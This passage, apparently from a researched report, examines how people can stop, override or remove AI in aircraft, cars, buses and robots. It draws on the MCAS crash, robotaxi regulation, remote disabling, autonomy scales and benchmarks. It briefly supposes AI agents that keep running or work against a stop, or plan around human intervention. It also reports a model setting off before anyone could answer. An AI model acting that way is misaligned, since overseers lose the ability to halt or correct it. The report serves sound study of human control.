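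| Networked: a railway | One halted train affects the others on the line | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers assess it and act |
| Distributed: an AI agent using many services | A stop at one site leaves the rest running, and the agent may work against it | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each only in part |

Stopping a parked taxi, like stopping the escalator, is safe and takes no special knowledge. The designer of a stop button for such a taxi would also have to weigh making the button easy to notice against the risk of pranks. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing it had caught. Boston's transit authority ran a publicity campaign after the escalator accident of February 2026.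 When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

Stopping the taxi once it is moving is more like shutting down a chemical plant, because the steps have to happen in the right order. The car has seconds to steer, brake and secure itself. Plant engineers often arrange equipment so that a loss of power or signal drives the process towards a safe state. That is harder in a car, because the safe place to stop changes as the car moves and something has to steer the car there.

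Plants also have separate safety controllers, much like the independent emergency layer Barez wants for robots. But attackers can target these controllers too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram such controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

Refinery rules are one model for dividing authority between the person who sees a danger and the person who can deal with it. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A taxi company could similarly let any passenger request a stop and let the driving system or company staff choose where to stop. But a passenger who sees a pedestrian the car has failed to detect needs to be able to brake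 immediately.

The railway comparison applies to a vehicle in traffic. When one car stops, the cars behind it have to stop too, and a command that stops a whole fleet may leave cars standing at many junctions at once. A remote operator sees the road through the car's cameras but may not know that an ambulance is approaching from a side street.

Vehicles come closest to Perez's fourth kind when their AI runs partly on a server or can plan around human intervention. Most driverless cars have their driving computer on board, so they are less dispersed than a software agent. A moving car therefore belongs mostly in the same group as the chemical plant, and the main danger in stopping it is that someone removes a function while the car still needs it.

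### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

An airliner accident in 2019 shows that an override can work as designed and still leave the crew unable to recover. On 10 March a Boeing 737 MAX 8 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi and crashed about six minutes later, killing all 157 people on board. The pilots were trying to override conventional automation, which followed fixed rules that engineers had written, did not learn from experience and could not plan around the crew's actions.

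The system, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the aircraft's tail. The stabiliser's angle, or trim, determines whether the nose tends to rise or fall when nobody is pulling or pushing on the controls. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a 737's stabiliser can move automatically, or the pilots can move it with switches on their control columns or a wheel they turn by hand. The columns move the elevators, the hinged surfaces that raise or lower the nose directly.

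MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when the wing appeared to meet the air at too steep an angle, if the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. It took that angle from a single sensor. According to EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the official Ethiopian account, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right sensor read about 15. The false reading also set off a vibrating stall warning on the captain's control column and corrupted his speed and height displays.

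On the stabiliser's scale, 0 is fully nose-down, 4 is neutral and 17 is fully nose-up. Just before MCAS first acted, the stabiliser was at 4.6.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS trims nose-down for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up with his switches for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again; the captain's switches cut it short, and he trims up for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
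| 05:40:38 | The crew turns off the electric trim with the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, without effect | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | After restoring electric trim, the crew makes two short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS trims nose-down for about 5 seconds | 1.0 |

The captain's trim switches overrode MCAS, but it acted again about five seconds after he released them. If an override lapses by itself, the person has to keep repeating it, and each time may undo only part of what the machine has done.

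The cutout switches gave a lasting override by disconnecting the electric trim. MCAS kept running and issued a third command, but the stabiliser did not move. The pilots could no longer use the trim motor either. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* noted that only the hand-operated wheel remained. On earlier 737s, pilots could turn off the automatic trim and keep their own electric trim, but on the MAX, according to the encyclopedia article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*, both switches disabled all electrical control of the stabiliser.

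The wheel was hard to turn because of the aircraft's speed and the position of its tail surfaces. The engines had stayed near take-off power, and the speed had risen past the 340-knot limit to between 360 and 375 knots. Air loads grow with the square of speed, so they were more than twice those at the 238 knots the crew had selected. The pilots were also pulling back on the columns with an average force of 94 pounds to hold the nose up against the stabiliser. This raised the elevators, which put a load on the stabiliser that made the wheel harder to turn in the direction they needed. Easing off the columns would have relieved that load, but the nose would have dropped, and the aircraft was only 1,500 feet above the airfield when they cut the electric trim. The first officer tried the wheel and within seconds told the captain that it was not working.

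More than two minutes after the crew cut power to the trim motor, the captain said "Put them up", and they restored it. The inquiry, quoted by FlightGlobal, said they were probably looking for another way to relieve a force it called "unbearable". They needed the motor, but restoring its power also allowed MCAS to operate again. After MCAS activated for the last time, the nose fell from half a degree above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below it in 3.5 seconds. The recording ended less than half a minute later, with the aircraft in a dive steeper than 40 degrees.

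The crew carried out this sequenced stop in the wrong order. If they had used the electric trim to bring the stabiliser back towards 4.6 before disconnecting the trim, they would have had much less to do by hand. A stall warning, false speeds and repeated ground-proximity alarms made it hard for the crew, whose first officer had 361 hours of flying experience, to see this in time.

Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. EAIB's probable cause, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, was repeated MCAS commands triggered by the false sensor reading. The French investigators, BEA (2023), accepted that account of MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, particularly before MCAS first acted. The objection has some merit because the crew left the engines near take-off power, and the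 speed later made the wheel harder to turn. The design was still at fault, since one faulty sensor could cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The crew had a written procedure, issued after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had warned operators that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim, and Ethiopian Airlines had added the warning to its flight manual. Aviation Week could not tell from the interim report whether the airline's pilots had received anything further about MCAS.

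Regulators then grounded the whole fleet worldwide, for 20 months according to Flightradar24, while they and Boeing changed the aircraft. Under the FAA's directive of November 2020, MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot hold the nose up with the columns alone. The FAA also required new pilot training, including simulator time. A crew that cuts the electric trim today still has to turn the wheel by hand, but it should have far less MCAS movement to undo.

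## How far the AI can be taken out of the vehicle

The crew of flight 302 could not cut off MCAS without also losing the motor that moved the stabiliser. Removing an AI from a machine can likewise take away something the operator needs. A person can still drive the machine if the AI worked through controls designed for people, but not if the AI was the only thing connected to the steering and brakes.

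### Kits made to come out

ROBOpilot is a robot that takes the pilot's place in a light aircraft. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DZYNE Technologies first flew it on 9 August 2019, for two hours in a 1968 Cessna 206, according to General Aviation News' *ROBOpilot makes first flight* (2019). Installers remove the seats and attach the robot to the seat rails, Space War reported. The robot grips the yoke, the aircraft's hand control, and pushes the rudder and brake pedals much as a pilot would.

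The ROBOpilot kit makes no permanent change to the aircraft, so a mechanic who takes out the robot and refits the seats has an ordinary Cessna again. Machines in fiction often have a mind that someone can pull out by hand, and ROBOpilot comes close to that. But the same design makes the robot harder to override in the air, because it sits where a pilot would.

The Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) is a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. DARPA's *ALIAS Pushes the Envelope on Aircraft Automation* (2016) describes a "tailorable, drop-in, removable kit" that lets existing aircraft fly with a smaller crew, but still with a pilot in the cockpit. One version, from Aurora Flight Sciences, combined cameras, robotic controls, a tablet and speech recognition, and worked under a pilot's supervision. A system that monitors the cockpit and moves the existing controls needs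 few connections to the aircraft's own wiring, which should make it easier to remove.

Aurora's kit could also move between aircraft. By the end of 2016, ALIAS technology had flown in two Cessna 208 Caravans and a Diamond DA-42, according to I-Connect007's *ALIAS Pushes the Envelope on Aircraft Automation* (2016). The Engineer reported that adapting the system to another aircraft took up to 30 days. That time includes teaching the system about the new aircraft, so it is a poor guide to how long a mechanic would need to remove the kit from the old one.

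Add-on units for cars are even easier to remove. The American company comma sells a small device that an owner mounts on the windscreen and plugs into the wiring of the car's factory camera. It has no motors of its own, but sends commands to the car's electric steering and brakes while the driver watches the road and can take over at any time. Unplugging it takes minutes and restores the factory lane-keeping. Because the driver was already responsible for the driving, removing the device leaves no gap in control unless someone unplugs it while it is steering through a bend.

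Adding such a unit can be riskier than taking it out, because it may interfere with safety functions that came with the car. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) scheduled a workshop for 10 December 2026 on aftermarket changes to driver assistance. According to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), the agency wants to balance owners' freedom to alter their cars against keeping safety-critical functions working.

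### Aircraft and cars that keep their manual controls

ALIAS also produced an optionally piloted aircraft, which has a working cockpit but can fly with nobody aboard. According to DARPA, a Black Hawk helicopter retrofitted with Sikorsky's MATRIX autonomy system flew empty over Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in February 2022. A crew that wants to fly such a helicopter has little reason to remove the AI, since the pilots can get in and take the controls. Engineers could presumably remove the system, but this is a bigger job than lifting a robot off its seat rails, because automation that flies an aircraft from take-off to landing must be connected to everything a pilot would operate.

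All of this has to happen on the ground. When the helicopter is flying with nobody aboard, only a radio command can override the AI.

Waymo's Jaguar keeps its steering wheel and pedals, so a licensed driver should be able to drive it after Waymo's technicians have removed the added sensors, the computer and the second battery. That is a workshop job, but a police officer at the roadside doesn't need it done, because she can drive the car in manual mode within minutes. Most of the roughly 1,307 robotaxis that Tesla has registered in Texas are modified Model Ys, according to International Business Times Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026), so they also have ordinary controls.

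The AI gets harder to remove as manufacturers combine more functions in one computer. If the computer that drives the car also runs its emergency braking or stability control, removing it leaves a human driver with less protection than an ordinary car offers, and the car may not start. Keeping the driving computer separate adds weight, wiring and expense, and helps only when someone wants to remove the AI.

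### Vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals

Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, builds a box-shaped taxi for four passengers that can travel in either direction. It has no brake pedal because it is "designed never to be operated by a human driver", according to the company's application for a federal exemption, summarised in the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). Without its AI, the taxi has to be towed. NHTSA noted in a letter about Zoox's demonstration rides that remote assistants monitor the vehicles and help when needed, but they can't replace the AI because their assistance depends on a working driving system on board.

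Tesla's two-seat Cybercab is a less clear case. NHTSA described it as lacking "permanently attached, conventional manual controls", in a document quoted by WardsAuto. The words "permanently attached" matter because Tesla also builds Cybercabs with a steering wheel and pedals. These are usually engineering or test vehicles in which a person supervises the software, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. The detachable part of a Cybercab is therefore the steering wheel, rather than the AI as in a Cessna with ROBOpilot. If the AI were removed, Tesla could perhaps fit manual controls in its place, but an owner or a fire crew could not.

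Emergency workers who have passed Tesla's badge check can move a Cybercab with its touchscreen. A touchscreen can control the wheels only through the car's electronics, so this method may well fail if a technician removes the driving computer or a crash destroys it.

The table compares the designs. The times are rough estimates based on the work involved.

| Design | What comes out | Who can do it | Time | Who can drive or fly it afterwards |
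|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma unit | A device on the windscreen | The owner | Minutes | The same driver as before |
| ROBOpilot | The robot and its mounting | An aircraft mechanic | Hours | A pilot, once the seats are back |
| Black Hawk with MATRIX | Computers and their links to the flight controls | Specialist engineers | Days or longer | A helicopter crew |
| Waymo's Jaguar | Sensors, computer and second battery | Waymo's technicians | Hours to days | Any licensed driver |
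| Zoox taxi, Cybercab | The only means of driving | The manufacturer | Hours to days | Nobody, unless the manufacturer fits controls |

### US rules on vehicles without manual controls

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and they may not sell a vehicle that fails one. Those standards were written on the assumption that a human would be driving. The braking standard, for instance, requires a brake the driver works by foot. A company whose vehicle has no pedals can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption, argue that the standard does not apply to its vehicle, or wait for NHTSA to change the standard.

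At Zoox's request, NHTSA exempted it from parts of eight federal safety standards from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, reasoning that its taxi is at least as safe overall as one that complies. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and Zoox had 105 at the time. The Federal Register notice (2026) also lets NHTSA keep control through "Operational Authorizations", which it can update as the technology matures. CarScoops (2026), citing Reuters, added that Zoox's remote operators must be in the United States and that the government can withdraw the exemption over a serious safety problem. Smart Cities Dive reported that Zoox still had to meet Nevada's and California's requirements before it could charge for rides there.

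The exemption does not certify the AI's driving. NHTSA pointed out that no federal performance requirements exist for automated driving systems, and that it could not demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. It could ask whether the taxi stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal, an example from Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). A three-year, $5 million project with an industry body is meant to produce the first performance standards.

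Tesla certified the Cybercab as fully compliant with federal safety standards and began charging for rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same week, covering about 1,000 vehicles, and sent Tesla 21 questions, including whether it had certified the car with manual controls temporarily installed and then removed them. Tesla replied by the deadline of 30 October, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public version contains no answers. By early December, NHTSA had announced no conclusion, and Tesla had begun selling Cybercabs to invited private buyers.

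NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists proposed amendments to the standards on gear shifting, windscreen defrosting and wiping, tyre placards and brakes, and says individual exemptions may become unnecessary once the whole programme is complete. A lighting proposal that followed in October would let vehicles that only an AI can drive omit hand-operated turn signals, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*.

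None of the amendments was final at the start of December 2026. *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉 Cybercab 合规路径将明确*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on 3 December, reported that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, had told a workshop he expected final rules soon. Until then the old standards apply. The amendments would make it easier to leave out manual controls, but they don't settle how anyone would move the vehicle after its AI has failed. NHTSA is using guidance, which is weaker than a standard, to address dealings with emergency crews, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash.

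### Removal by software

Deleting an AI's software has much the same effect on the vehicle as unbolting its computer. A person can still drive a Jaguar without the driving software, but a Cybercab without it is stuck. Deleting software, however, needs no workshop, can reach thousands of vehicles in days, and is easy to undo as long as the company keeps a copy. Normally only the company can do it, because modern vehicles are generally built to reject software that their maker has not approved.

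Companies nearly always replace the software rather than delete it. In June 2026, for example, Waymo recalled 3,871 copies of its fifth-generation driving system, the ones able to drive on freeways with nobody aboard, not the Jaguars that carried them. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, gives the chronology.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six times in Phoenix, Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones |
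| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the cars' response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install new software |
| 25 June | Freeway service begins to resume |
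| 29 June | All the driverless cars have the new software |
| 2 July | Waymo submits the recall report |

Waymo's cars did not have to go anywhere for the recall, whereas an ordinary owner has to take a recalled car to a dealer. The restriction covered freeways, so the cars could still operate on other streets. All affected cars had the remedy three days before Waymo submitted the report.

Waymo restricted where the AI could drive without changing it, and later updated the AI itself. The restriction took effect long before anyone knew how to fix the fault. The updated version recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other freeway hazards, and slows down when it detects that it may be in one. Whether the update replaced one AI with another depends partly on definitions, since most of the program probably stayed the same. The restriction did more for safety in the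 short run, because 28 days passed between the second restriction and the first updates. The first restriction was less successful. Waymo lifted it after improving how the cars handled closures, and the cars then entered construction zones by a different route.

Waymo could act this quickly partly because it owns the cars. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* pointed out that there are no individual owners who might neglect to update them. The article also reported no injuries from the fault and said Waymo's newer vans, which use a sixth-generation system, were unaffected. Waymo issued another recall in November 2026.

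### One unit and the rest of the fleet

If a technician had removed the computer from one of the seven cars after the events of 18 May, the other 3,870 systems would have kept the same fault, and another car could have driven between the same cones that evening. Taking a bad human driver off the road removes that driver's habits, but an AI's driving behaviour is in its software, which every vehicle with the same version shares. The seven cars made their mistake on one day in one region, which suggests a common cause far more strongly than seven separate accidents would.

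An AI system's design can survive the destruction of its hardware. Janes (2020) reported that a landing accident damaged both ROBOpilot and its Cessna after a two-hour flight. By September 2020, the Air Force laboratory was flying a new robot in a different Cessna 206. The design's survival was welcome in this case because the engineers had found and corrected the cause of the accident.

Removing one unit is still worthwhile if the fault lies in that unit, such as a misaligned sensor or a damaged cable. It also protects the people around the vehicle while engineers look for the cause. If the fault lies in the shared software, somebody has to restrict or replace it in every vehicle, which a person standing next to one of them can't do. A company may be able to update every car at once, but a bad update could introduce the same new fault in all of them.

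### Who holds the connection

A company that can update a vehicle over a mobile network may also be able to disable it. This differs from removing the AI, because the AI and its hardware can stay in place, and it can also be done to a vehicle that has no AI. Whoever controls the connection has this power, and that may be neither the owner nor the person in the driver's seat. Private buyers of the Cybercab will face a mild form of remote disabling. The car costs $29,990 but can't be used without a $299 monthly subscription, so if the owner stops paying, it will not move, even though the car and its AI are intact.

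In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct digital access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics. This access ran over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card and included the battery and power supply controls. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or put it out of use. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures out.

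Yutong replied that software could not manipulate the steering, braking or acceleration, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reported that the company also said updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. The claim about steering does not contradict Ruter's finding, which concerned the power supply, because a bus without power stops running even if nobody has touched its steering. The claim about updates is harder to reconcile with the access Ruter found, although access does not prove that anyone meant to use it for harm. The connection was not as well hidden as one would expect of a secret means of disabling buses, according to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025).

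Someone other than the maker might also be able to use such a connection. Experts also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The platform's provider has since fixed them, but an intruder who had found them first might have gained some of the maker's access.

Cutting the link is easy on this bus because only one channel connects its critical functions to the outside world. That would stop Yutong, or an intruder using the same channel, from sending a new command to the battery system. Software already on the bus would remain, so an instruction stored there in advance could still take effect. The human driver could keep driving the bus, but it would lose its wireless updates, including security fixes. The VDL bus already does without wireless updates, since changes to its software require a physical connection, as ScandAsia noted.

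Ruter chose a middle course. It is building firewalls and a way to delay signals to the bus, so that its staff can inspect an update before it arrives. The bus can still receive repairs through updates, and the operator can refuse a harmful command if the staff recognise it.

The American response has focused on which manufacturers have remote access to cars. The House of Representatives was due to vote in the week of 7 December 2026 on a bill to ban sales of Chinese vehicles, according to Dautermann (2026) in *Foley Automotive Update*. The ban would keep Chinese manufacturers from gaining this access to new cars sold in the United States, but other manufacturers that update their cars remotely would keep theirs.

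Ruter expects buses to become harder to isolate as they gain driver assistance and autonomy and their systems become more tightly integrated. A driverless bus would also lose its remote assistance when the link went down, and would have to find somewhere to stop on its own.

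## How autonomy is assessed in vehicles and robots

The most widely used scale of vehicle autonomy is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, which grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Most of the levels differ in who drives and who has to respond when the system cannot go on. If the driver assistance on a bus fails, for example, the driver carries on without it, but a driverless bus has no driver to take over if its AI fails.

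| Level | Who drives | Who responds when the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person | The same person |
| 1 | A person, while the system either steers or controls speed | The same person |
| 2 | A person, who supervises while the system does both | The same person |
| 3 | The system, within set conditions | A person, when the system asks |
| 4 | The system, within set conditions | The system |
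| 5 | The system, without such limits | The system |

A Level 2 system may steer and brake for an hour on a motorway, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver because she must watch the road and correct the system's mistakes. At Level 3 she can stop watching, but she must take over promptly when the system signals her to. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over when the hard shoulder is clear. They are still Level 3 because a Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition whenever one is needed.

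A level applies to a feature while it is switched on, so one car can operate at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in a car park. The level also describes the roles the designers intended for the driver and the system, regardless of how well either performs. A driver who ignores the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver, and a Level 4 system that drives badly is still at Level 4.

Human control does not shrink steadily from Level 0 to Level 5. Every level up to 3 implies that a person can take control. A Level 2 system disengages as soon as the driver asks, according to *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's copy of the table of roles in J3016, and the design of a Level 3 system depends on a person being able to take over. At Levels 4 and 5 the manufacturer decides, so the level alone doesn't show whether a person can take control. SAE International notes that the manufacturer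 may let a person take over, provide no means of doing so, or deliberately block a takeover to reduce the risk of a crash.

### Who decides, and who needs help

Other scales grade decision-making rather than driving. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to the ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in the 1970s for operating undersea machines remotely. At level 1, the human decides everything unaided. Over levels 2 to 4, the computer lists options, then narrows them down, then recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts without waiting for the human, and the levels differ in whether it informs the human afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether. The robot that waits for permission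 in the off-switch game is roughly at level 5.

A single autonomy rating suits one decision better than a whole machine. In a self-driving taxi, for example, the passenger chooses the destination, but the AI decides when to brake without asking her. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) recounts how Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later extended the scale to four separate functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

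The upper levels still don't specify whether the human can undo what the computer has done. MCAS moved the stabiliser of flight 302 without asking the crew, which puts it at level 7 or above, but the captain could counter its movements with his trim switches.

Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework developed under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, grades an uncrewed system separately on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from humans. This prevents a system from being rated highly autonomous just because it can do an easy job without help. For example, a robot crossing an empty car park and one searching a collapsed building may both work for an hour without help, but the second has a harder mission in a harder environment.

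Human independence in ALFUS describes how much a machine needs people, not how much people can do to it. A robot may or may not have a button that lets anyone stop it, regardless of how much help it needs.

### Grading AI agents by the user's role

Many new scales for AI agents have appeared since language models made such agents practical. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts these scales by whether they grade the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades the user's role.

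| Level | The user's role | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Direct the work, calling on the agent when needed |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the work and take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Pause the agent and request changes, perhaps with no way to take control |
| 4 | Approver | Approve or reject an action when the agent asks |
| 5 | Observer | Watch, and use an emergency off-switch |

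This scale comes closer than the others to describing override, because it specifies what the user can do at each level. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its ability. For example, a very capable agent that has to ask before every step has little autonomy. To find an agent's level, they propose letting it attempt a set of tasks alone, then adding approvals, advice and closer collaboration until it succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines its level. The result depends on ability as well as design, since an agent working alone may fail because it stops to ask or because it isn't good enough.

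The scale is hard to apply to a self-driving taxi. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In a taxi that would be the passenger, whose role is close to an observer's. A remote assistant who advises the car is more like a consultant, and a police officer at the kerb has no place on the scale because she requested nothing. The Level 5 off-switch, which ends "all agent activity", would also leave a moving taxi without a driver.

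### California's disengagement reports

California measured autonomy in use by counting "disengagements", which companies testing automated cars had to report each year. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement occurred when the autonomous mode was deactivated because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. For a car with nobody at the wheel, it meant a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

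The last annual reports before the rules changed cover December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, compiled these figures from them.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between Zoox and Waymo. If disengagements occurred at random at a constant rate, Zoox's count of 20 would be consistent with a true average of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement, still well above Waymo's. However, the California DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, which test in different places and conditions, so the gap does not show that Zoox's system is three times as good.

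The companies also counted different things. The Robot Report noted that each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement, and Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) had made the same complaint years earlier. Even official accounts of the rule differ. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old rule covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is much broader than the definition in the Assembly's paper.

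A company could increase its miles per disengagement without improving the car. Suppose a car needs one takeover per 1,000 miles in the city and one per 10,000 on freeways. If it drives 50,000 miles on each, it has 55 disengagements, or one every 1,818 miles. If it drives 10,000 miles in the city and 90,000 on freeways, it has 19, or one every 5,263 miles. The company could also count only the takeovers it considers necessary for safety. If it counts 11 of the original 55, the figure rises from 1,818 to 9,091 miles. The figure would also rise if test drivers waited longer before intervening, but the tests would be more dangerous.

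The reports left out simulation, private roads, other states and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. The California State Assembly puts Waymo's total driving from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025 at 61.5 million miles, 32.3 million of them with passengers. The share of test miles driven with nobody at the wheel also grew. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) shows that these cars drove about 12 per cent of the previous year's 4.5 million test miles. In the last reports they drove nearly half of more than 9 million. These cars have no test driver to take over when something looks wrong, so their disengagements are not comparable with those of cars that have one.

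### What California counts now

The rules that California approved on 28 April 2026 ended disengagement reports. California DMV concluded that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, and it adopted a replacement that stakeholders had asked for. Companies now report several kinds of event, along with their mileage and crashes:

- **System failures**, when a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably.
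- **Immobilisations**, when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely.
- **Hard braking during tests**, when a car in autonomous mode slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles an hour or more.

The new measures are harder to manipulate in some ways. A braking threshold leaves less to a company's judgement than "necessary for safety" did. Immobilisation reports cover commercial service as well as tests, and they include how long the car was stopped, what staff tried first and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle.

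The reporting rules also have gaps. If a test driver takes over because working software has misjudged a cyclist, the company may conclude that nothing malfunctioned and report no system failure. The driver's own braking may not count either, because the braking rule covers the autonomous mode. And if a car blocks a lane for twenty minutes until a remote assistant's advice gets it moving, it does not count as immobilised under the definition, because nobody had to drive or retrieve it.

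None of these reports includes how often a car consults remote staff. From July 2028, the new state law that Moon describes will require companies to report their response times to incidents, but these won't show how often cars consult remote staff either. The few public figures come from the companies. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, wrote in November 2023 that remote staff assisted its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time in complex city driving. Cruise has since closed its taxi service, so the figure is weak evidence about today's fleets.

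The share of time a car spends in consultation also doesn't show how often it requests help. Three per cent of an hour is 108 seconds, which could be one long consultation or 36 consultations of three seconds each. A car that requests help 36 times an hour depends on its connection far more than a car that does so once. A company could lower the share without improving the AI's driving, by hiring faster staff or having its cars wait longer before requesting help.

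### A language model in charge of a robot

Robots have no counterpart to California's mileage reports, so researchers test them on tasks. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could control an office robot well enough to deliver butter. Their company, Andon Labs, used a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. The model chose commands such as driving forward, taking a photograph or going to a point on the map, and conventional software carried them out.

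The researchers gave six models five attempts at each of six tasks. For comparison, three people operated the same robot through a web page with the same commands, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. The averages across models in this table are calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
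| Pick out the bag with the butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left his desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until he confirms he has the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a route in steps of at most 4 metres | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 27% | 100% |
| All tasks | 40% | 27% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score among the models, ahead of Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robots. With five attempts per task, one lucky run adds 20 percentage points, and Sharrock and colleagues attribute the 60 per cent score for route planning to luck. The human score for waiting is also uncertain, because they report it as 67 per cent in the results and 50 per cent in their discussion of limitations. The overall gap between humans and models is too large for these problems to explain, but the models tested date from autumn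 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

The waiting task is the most relevant to human control, because a person cannot easily correct a robot that does not wait for a reply. One model, Grok 4, announced its delivery and set off for its charging dock six seconds later, before anyone could answer. In the full delivery, the robot could ask up to ten questions, and Gemini ER 1.5 failed three times because it asked too many. The score therefore depends on both competence and a rule about how much help is acceptable, much as miles per disengagement does.

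### Why software time horizons do not carry over

Researchers also express an AI's autonomy as a time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines this as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly software work, and the time horizon is not a measure of how long a robot can work unsupervised.

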